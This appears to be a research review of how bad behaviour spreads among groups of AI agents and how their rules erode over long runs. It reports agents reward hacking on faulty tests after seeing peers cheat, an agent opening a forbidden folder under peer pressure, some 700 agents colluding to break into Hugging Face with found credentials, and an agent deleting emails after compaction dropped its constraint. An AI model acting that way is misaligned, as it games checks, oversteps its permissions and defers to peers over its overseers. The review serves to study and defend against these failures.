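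Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new messages against warned agents. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agents with tasks to do also spread messages less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. On a simulated social network, the researchers could not produce a message that spread by persuasion alone. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts but no very successful ones.

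Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. An attacker who controls one agent on a shared computer often has no need to infect the others. Capable models aren't always safe, though. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for specific actions. The researchers optimised their messages mainly for Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and they expect that other methods might succeed where theirs failed. Anderson suggests that the spread may have been weak partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would arise in a real swarm.

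### Influence without an instruction

A message can shift an agent's preferences without mentioning them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a three-digit number, asked for its favourite animal, and repeated this for all 1,000 numbers. Being told to love 613 made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, more likely to answer "lion".

They then put six agents in a chain and told only the first to love the number. It wrote to the second agent, which wrote to the third, and so on. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal, and afterwards asked every agent for its favourite animal. They ran the same test with random numbers, because talking about any number can change the answers.

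The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often after conversations about the numbers linked to lions as after conversations about random numbers. The ratio fell to 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. Weckbecker and colleagues tested ten animals, and the effect was still statistically significant for six of them at the fourth agent but for only three at the sixth.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less so. The last agent answered 74.2% of questions about common misconceptions correctly after the first set and 73.8% after the second. With a neutral prompt and no conversation, the model scored 78.7%, so discussing numbers at all lowered the score by over ten times as much as the choice of number did. The machine-learning conference ICML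 lists *Thought Virus* with a new subtitle that replaces "viral misalignment" with "subliminal biases", a better description of these results.

Anderson considers such influence much harder to filter than an openly stated idea. But the agents in this experiment openly discussed their love of a number, which someone reading the messages could notice. The link between a number and a preference depends on the model, so running different models in the same group would probably weaken the effect, although an agent without the link could still repeat the number to one that has it.

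### Cheating after a colleague has cheated

Agents can also adopt bad behaviour because they see it succeed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It ran 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, on a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for every round it worked.

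Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could either report the problem or submit a correct program that failed the test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

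Working alone, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison appears to come from an experiment in which the cheats arose without any planting, so the teams with a cheat on record may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting cheats in the record. These are the percentages of agents that cheated in one of them:

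| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above its 7% when working alone, probably because the team instructions said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

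Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another comparison, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 68% still cheated when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or that the record may simply show them a program that passes. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the example matters too. The example may matter more than whether it came from a teammate, since 72 of 84 agents cheated when Vaid presented an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

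### How far the cheating spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

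Cheating carried over more strongly when an agent stayed in the same conversation than when a fresh agent took over. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents that stayed cheated on the next problem, which had an empty record. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents between tasks might remove most of the carry-over, provided the new agent cannot see the old record.

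A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. A second warning also helped. In a test with unlabelled programs and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

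tbreak reports a similar problem in a Google DeepMind study of agents writing mathematical proofs. The group had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to make the automatic grader accept fake proofs. The method spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by exposing fakes, warning others or refusing to take part, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

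In the purchasing team, the equivalent mistake would be marking a supplier check as accepted because the form is complete. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. Nearly all the experiments used programming problems with a planted first cheat, and about 80% of the agents ran Luna, so it is unclear how often such spread would start in ordinary office work.

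### Watching colleagues change their minds

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point in which the agent didn't need an example of rule-breaking to copy. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could obey the rule by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with messages from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

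| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

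In a reversal, a teammate first promised to obey the rule and later reported opening the file, without giving a reason or asking the agent to follow. Laurmaa suggests that the agent may recognise an argument as pressure but treat a change of mind as new information. Vaid's results also suggest that encouraging others to cheat adds little to the effect of the cheater's example. When the cheater endorsed its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

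The increase in Check Point's test is better evidence of peer influence than Vaid's results. Vaid's agents saw a program they could adapt, usually with a label showing what the system had decided. The Check Point agent already knew how to open a folder, and no automatic check approved its teammates' behaviour. But Check Point tested one unnamed model and adjusted the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided. An agent more firmly committed to the rule might change less. Check Point also sells software for controlling agents.

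Vaid's agents often justified copying earlier cheats by saying that those had been accepted. By contrast, the Check Point agent never mentioned a teammate in more than 400 violations after a reversal, and it gave no explanation in about 90% of them. A company investigating such a violation would need to know which messages the agent had read beforehand.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

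OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must use a specified weakness to break into test programs. For these tests, it had turned off filters that normally restrict hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but all could download software from the same package server, and some found they could leave messages in its stored files.

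- **July 8:** One agent with an impossible task started a message board on the server and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.
- **July 9:** Agents began organising joint projects to get a passing score on tasks they could not complete honestly.
- **July 10:** One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them.
- **July 11:** Agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others left their projects to join the attack. They hoped to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.
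- **July 12 and 13:** Activity fell as many runs ended, including those of the main coordinators.

About 1,200 agents used the board in this period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Some of this behavior spread through imitation, and some spread because agents followed instructions from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided further. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Coordinators also persuaded agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

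### Whether the board changed the agents

Anderson points out that the board may have attracted agents that were already breaking rules, since agents were unlikely to find it unless they were looking for ways to cheat. The investigators' account supports this, because most of the agents that went looking had impossible tasks and explored the package server for a way around them. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the board.

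There is also evidence that the board changed what agents did. Attacking an outside company goes well beyond cheating on a test, and most of the agents were working on other projects until someone posted a method that worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack then quickly joined in. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". Redwood Research adds that some agents may have found the board by accident, without having planned to collude.

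The high participation rate doesn't show that the agents became more willing to do harm, because the board also gave them credentials, tools and a working method. Some may have been willing from the start but unable to act. Wijk and colleagues selected transcripts of agents that had used the board, so their figures include no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board. Most likely, the board attracted agents already looking for a way to cheat and directed them towards a more serious offence than they could have committed alone. How much it changed their willingness is unknown.

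Randomly giving some agents access to a board would help answer this, as long as the others had the same tools and information. Vaid and Check Point controlled what their agents saw, and both found large effects. But the rule-breaking they studied, opening a forbidden folder or cheating on a programming test, is a much smaller step than attacking a company.

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. Redwood Research argues that this training may teach a general habit of complying with requests from peers and copying them, even when the peers are doing something wrong. The habit is valuable in ordinary use because a supplier checker, for example, can't do its job without acting on the coordinator's requests.

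The three researchers who investigated spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the models in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Tracing the spread

Removing the agent that started a bad behaviour does not fix the agents it has already spread to. Several research groups have therefore built tools that use the pattern of messages between agents to look for affected ones.

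*G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the group of agents as a graph and trains a graph neural network to detect suspicious agents, partly from what their neighbours write. It can then cut those agents' links. Its developers tested it on attacks through prompts, tools and memory, with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it also worked on larger groups without retraining.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to reconstruct the route of an attack and repair the damage. Their graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, so it can show that the supplier checker was honest in round one and compromised in round two. PropGuard works in five steps:

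1. A small neural network gives every agent's response a risk score.
2. An inspector, which is a separate language model, starts from the riskiest points and follows the links to connected ones. At each step, it adds another point or stops.
3. A second language model reads the selected points and decides which are harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself.
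4. The software treats a harmful point as a source if no other harmful point leads to it.
5. It repairs the sources, for example by removing an instruction or cleaning a memory entry, and then reruns the later steps that depended on them.

Yan and colleagues train the inspector on simulated attacks whose routes they know. Its reward for selecting a set of points *H* is

*R*(*H*) = *λ*₁ F1(*H*, *Z*) + *λ*₂ Σ (*p*(*v*) − *γ*), summed over every point *v* in *H*

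Here *Z* is the set of points the attack affected, and F1 measures how well *H* matches it. The risk score of point *v* is *p*(*v*), *γ* is a fixed cost for adding a point, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each part. Adding a point is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the match enough or has a high risk score.

The researchers compared both tools on the same attacks, using agents that ran GPT-4o-mini. The figures below are the percentages of agents that remained compromised after prompt injections in common-sense questions:

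| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 52.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Tree | 50.0 | 27.3 | 18.0 |
| Star | 56.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Random | 44.7 | 27.3 | 18.3 |

PropGuard did better than G-Safeguard against attacks through tools, leaving 6.3% to 9.0% of agents compromised, compared with 16.3% to 26.7%. For memory attacks, the ranges were 5.0% to 7.7% with PropGuard and 11.3% to 18.3% with G-Safeguard. On maths problems, G-Safeguard barely helped in some topologies. Challenger and Inspector, the two reviewer methods that Huang and colleagues had found useful against faulty agents, made the maths results worse in every topology. In the chain topology, they raised the share of compromised agents from 24.7% to about 40%.

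Reducing the number of compromised agents did not always protect more tasks. On common-sense questions in the chain topology, PropGuard and G-Safeguard each protected 75% of tasks, and the attack succeeded in the rest. Repairing agents worked better than cutting them off. In the random topology, the full version of PropGuard protected 83.3% of the common-sense tasks, while a version that removed suspicious points without repairing them protected 76.7%.

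In the main tests, PropGuard stepped in after only three rounds, and the attacks all came from planted text, such as a false memory entry. Yan and colleagues did not test the kind of imitation Vaid found, where each agent may write its own cheat and no message contains a malicious instruction. A detector might catch this imitation if it could recognise the cheating itself. Subtle influence would probably be harder to catch, because PropGuard first has to find a response that looks risky.

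Rerunning the affected steps also doesn't undo what has already happened outside the group. If PropGuard traced a false account number in the purchasing team back to a forged invoice, it could correct the case file and have the payer prepare a new order. But to prevent the loss, the company would have to run the trace before the payer sends any money.

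## How a system prompt loses influence during a long run

An agent can stop following its instructions without copying another agent's bad behaviour. Suppose the purchasing team's payer agent has a rule in its system prompt to ask a person before paying into a new bank account. It follows the rule for a few hundred invoices, then pays a new account without asking. The rule may no longer be in the text the model reads, because the software replaced or summarised it. Or the rule may still be there, word for word, but have less effect than it did at the start.

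An engineer can tell which by finding the model call that produced the payment and searching its context for the rule. Four causes are worth checking:

| Cause | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing context | It stays, among more and more other text | The payer has read 300 invoices since its instructions |
| Instructions absorbed from other agents | It stays, but colleagues' messages pull the other way | The coordinator keeps stressing speed, and the payer begins to put speed first |
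| Handoff | The software replaces the prompt that held it and keeps the conversation | Another agent takes over the payments under a prompt without the rule |
| Compaction | It disappears if the summary leaves it out | A manager gave the rule in a message, and the summary lists only unpaid invoices |

Prompt drift is a lasting change in how well an agent follows its system prompt, beyond ordinary variation between runs. A growing context, or instructions the agent absorbs during the run, can cause it while the prompt stays the same. A handoff or compaction can change the instructions themselves, so the agent may still be following its current text well. Changes that an agent saves for later runs are a separate problem.

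### Drift in early chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French. Their main results come from 200 conversations between copies of the 2023 model LLaMA2-chat-70B, with randomly paired prompts.

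The researchers measured compliance by going back to each round, replacing the partner's message with a fixed probe question, and having the model answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Because the question stayed the same, a steady fall in the average score had to come from the preceding conversation.

The scores fell over the eight rounds. The model also gradually began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only pick up from the way the partner wrote. Compliance dropped even when the partner had no system prompt, so competing instructions cannot fully explain the decline.

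Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. For each token a model writes, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. The system prompt's share at step *t* is

*π*(*t*) = Σ *α*ₜ,ᵢ, summed over every token *i* in the system prompt

where *α*ₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token *i*. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of 200 tokens would get 10% of it in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

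In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, however, the measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly flat within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. The researchers suggest that text written under a prompt stays similar to that prompt, while the partner's messages add unrelated material that competes with it. They proved a version of this for a simplified transformer.

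Declining attention to the system prompt may cause the drift, but this is still a hypothesis, because the experiments showed only that attention and compliance fell together. Changing the prompt's share of attention from *π* to *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, could raise compliance. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. But extra attention to the prompt might raise compliance whatever caused the drift, so this result doesn't confirm the hypothesis. The method also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model doesn't normally have.

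### Drift inherited from another agent

Models from 2025 resist ordinary pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. An agent could not do both. The researchers measured drift as

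*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*

Here *A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that fit the opposite goal, and *T* is the total budget. A fund invested entirely according to its instructions scores 0, one invested entirely against them scores 1, and one with a quarter of its money in the wrong stocks scores 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed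 the system prompt.

In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions until it reached a threshold and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps, ten of them after the switch was due. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps.

Some of what looks like drift may be confusion about the instructions. Menon and colleagues tested system prompts with and without an explicit requirement that agents use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly with the requirement and struggled without it. Most other models improved slightly or not at all when it was included.

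How well a model obeys its system prompt in a quick check does not predict how well it resists drift either. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt at the start of a run, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, but it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user.

The researchers repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models recovered there after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The first takeover test used the history of a single GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might change which models look resistant.

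A company that replaces a misbehaving agent should be careful about passing on its transcript, because even a better model may continue the misbehavior after reading the whole record.

### Handoffs in Swarm and its successor

Some software passes on the transcript by design. Swarm, a sample library that OpenAI published in 2024, is built around handoffs, in which one agent transfers an active conversation to another. The code in OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* keeps one list of messages and puts the active agent's instructions in front of it at every model call. When an agent calls a transfer tool, the code switches to the new agent's instructions and adds a line telling the model to adopt the new persona immediately. The earlier messages stay in the list, so the new agent has "complete knowledge of your prior conversation".

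Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* reported that OpenAI replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that takes over a conversation still sees all of it unless the developer adds a filter, for example to remove tool calls. OpenAI's release notes show that version 0.6.0 changed this default by packing the history into a single message, and that version 0.7.0 made the packing optional again. A company that updates the library should therefore check what its agents inherit.

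Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also passes on the message history. It removes system messages first because one agent's instructions can easily confuse another, according to AISI's *Multi Agent*.

When one agent hands a conversation to another, any rule that appeared only in the first agent's prompt stops applying, even though the conversation looks continuous to the user. The first agent's replies also stay in the conversation, where they can serve as examples of how to behave. If the supplier checker skipped its checks and then handed the conversation to the payer, the payer would read a long record of unchecked approvals.

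Menon and colleagues tested a similar case. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they replaced its system prompt with an instruction to reduce emissions, keeping the history and not announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Swarm's line about the new persona might have helped the models that didn't switch, but the researchers didn't test that.

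### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction usually has the opposite effect to a handoff, because the software keeps the system prompt and rewrites the history. Rules in the system prompt are then fairly safe, unlike rules that came in messages. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* by giving three models the same company rules in different places and then compacting the context. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

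Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on a real incident. In February 2026, an assistant called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

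Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing constraint explains much of the problem but not all. One summary, for example, also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

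In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories, of about 220,000 tokens for GPT-5.4-mini and 100,000 for the other summarisers. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The share ranged from almost none, for methods that keep only the latest messages, to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting, though GPT-5.4-mini kept only 6.7% in its worst. Many more constraints survived in shorter histories, including about 90% in one set of 10,000-token histories.

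Stronger models also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original. The rules were in the first user message, and the summary instructions explicitly told the model to keep constraints. Of the three rules, on average 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

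The average summary lacked 0.51 rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise over time may come from this difference between models, since GPT models probably made up a larger share of the runs with many compactions. The researchers also forced compaction much earlier than usual for models with large context windows, so an ordinary run would be compacted fewer times.

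Salle and colleagues then examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. If the same pattern held for the payer, a summary of its work would probably keep the list of invoices but might well lose a manager's instruction not to pay a certain supplier.

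A company that monitors only the quality of the work could miss lost rules, because the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how often the software compacted their contexts. A lost rule also may not lead to a violation. In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it.

### Whether the summary or the agent is at fault

Chen's main experiment connects lost rules to violations more directly. Seven models received a rule, worked for a while, and then got a request that would break it. None violated the rule while it was in the full context. After compaction, the average violation rate was 30%. Among the runs whose summaries a judge model examined, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made losing the rule more likely. Compaction affected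 company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more than general safety norms, which the models tend to follow without being told.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the percentages of 15 trials in which the agent broke a company rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
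| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the model that wrote the summary determines the outcome and the acting agent does not. The table supports the claim about the summary. GLM-5.1 looks safe with its own summaries but breaks the rule in about half the trials with any other model's. But the acting agent seems to matter too, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranges from 33% to 93% depending on which agent acts. A company that uses a cheaper model to write its summaries should test that model separately.

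*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a review from November 2026, suggests instead that rules disappear because software rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. The review points out that agents solved as many programming tasks when software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when it summarised. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose its rules. In Chen's tests, cutting off the oldest messages without rewriting anything led to the most violations (38%), while a method that always kept the oldest message led to none. Whether the software keeps the text that contains the rule seems to matter most.

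### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for how much a group's behaviour has changed. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four categories, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

*ASI* = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

Each letter is the average of three measures:

- *C*, response consistency, covers the meaning of the answers, the steps of reasoning and how well confidence matches accuracy.
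- *T*, tool use, covers which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what settings.
- *I*, coordination between agents, covers how often they agree, how many messages a handoff takes and whether they keep to their roles.
- *B*, behavioural boundaries, covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in.

A group that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in these categories would have an index of 0.81. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

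Rath projected a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, by simulating 847 workflows rather than measuring running agents. The estimate that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and the projected benefits of Rath's three remedies also come from simulation. Rath modelled the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how such agents change over time.

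The index could still be a useful checklist for monitoring, but it measures change rather than obedience. A payer that had always ignored the rule about new accounts would look stable, and starting to follow the rule after a correction would make it look less stable. Rath also does not show how the weights were derived. The comparison of stable and drifting groups is partly circular, because human intervention is both a component of the index and one of the harms that drift supposedly causes.

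### Telling drift from chance

An agent's answers vary even when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and 99% at 0.7. Nicholson compared only wording, so many of the different answers may have meant the same thing. To detect drift, a company has to score whether the agent followed the rule, over enough trials to rule out luck.

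Li and colleagues' probe question is a good model for such a test. The company could copy the payer's context early in some runs and late in others, add the same request to pay a new account, and record whether the payer asks a person. Working on copies keeps the test from affecting real payments. Suppose early agents comply in 90 of 100 trials and late agents in 80 of 100. The standard comparison of two proportions is

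*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of trials, and *p* is the rate for all the trials together, here 0.85. This gives

*z* = 0.10 / √(0.85 × 0.15 × 0.02) ≈ 1.98

The result is only just significant at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.96. With 89 early successes instead of 90, *z* would be 1.76 and the result would not be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points, which includes both trivial and serious changes. The company would need about 200 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 80%.

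The formula also assumes independent trials. A hundred copies of one late context would show little about late agents in general, so the copies should come from many runs. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If the company made ten independent comparisons and nothing had changed, it would still have a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke rules in 59% of 27 trials after compaction and in 37% of 27 trials in which it had never received a rule. The same calculation gives a *z* of only about 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is therefore weak evidence for Chen's conclusion that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it.

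A significant drop shows that something changed but not what. Two further tests help to find the cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A fresh agent with the same prompt complies | Something in the accumulated context |
| A fresh agent also fails | A change in the prompt, the model or the tools |
| The late agent complies once someone restates the rule | The rule was missing or had too little influence |

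### Repeating, restarting or enforcing

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Li and colleagues reinserted the system prompt before the partner's messages, which worked better in late rounds than their attention method but used a lot of context. After compaction, software can add the rules back automatically. Chen calls this pinning, and in the main experiment it reduced violations to 0% while using about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of permitted actions.

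Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% in a two-option test, where guessing would be right half the time. Their tool reads only user messages, but in a swarm, many instructions come from other agents. A list that included those could preserve an attacker's instructions along with a manager's.

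Repeating a rule also leaves the model to decide whether to follow it. When a recent message falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel a pinned rule, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rule as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%.

Starting with a fresh context removes the accumulated text, including any bad example set by a predecessor. Tests by Menon and colleagues support this approach, since the newer models mostly followed their instructions until they inherited a drifted history. But a new agent usually needs notes about unfinished work, and those notes can omit a rule, just as a summary can. The company could reduce that risk by starting a new payer for each batch of invoices and giving it the full system prompt and a case file with fixed fields.

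Ordinary software can enforce some rules regardless of what the model has read. The payer's payment tool could refuse to pay any account not in the supplier register until a person approves it. Many of the rules in Chen's experiment, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, are equally easy to enforce. Chen's program detected violations by inspecting the agent's tool calls, and a similar program could have blocked those calls before they took effect.

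No study here compares the three methods directly. For the rule about new accounts, enforcement in software is clearly the safest, provided the payer has no other way to move money. Software cannot enforce instructions that require judgement, such as to be wary when a supplier gives an odd reason for changing banks. For those, the company has to rely on pinned instructions and short contexts, and test whether agents still comply late in a run.

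## How memory and editable instructions change later runs

A group of agents changes its behavior lastingly across runs only if state carries over from earlier runs, the model is updated or the environment changes. If the model, prompts, inputs, starting state and environment are the same each time, the thousandth run has the same possible outcomes as the first, with the same probabilities. Results then vary from run to run without a systematic trend.

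Many long-running groups carry information over from one session to the next. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents work eight hours a day, each agent starts a session with a summarised memory file in its prompt, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

### Repetition and carried state

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent with memory as a repeated cycle. Before each session, software searches the memory for entries that suit the new request. After the session, it updates the memory:

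*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the request in session *t*, *c*ₜ is the text that the search *ρ* retrieves, *τ*ₜ is the record of the session, and *U* is the update that turns the old memory *M*ₜ₋₁ into the new memory *M*ₜ. Every session begins with a fresh context, so an earlier session can affect a later one only through the memory or through something it changed in the environment, such as a file or a bank balance. If a company emptied the memory and restored the environment each time, every session would start from the same state.

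Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a simulation in which groups of agents live together for days, gives some evidence for this. When the company reran a configuration, the numbers varied but the overall pattern stayed the same.

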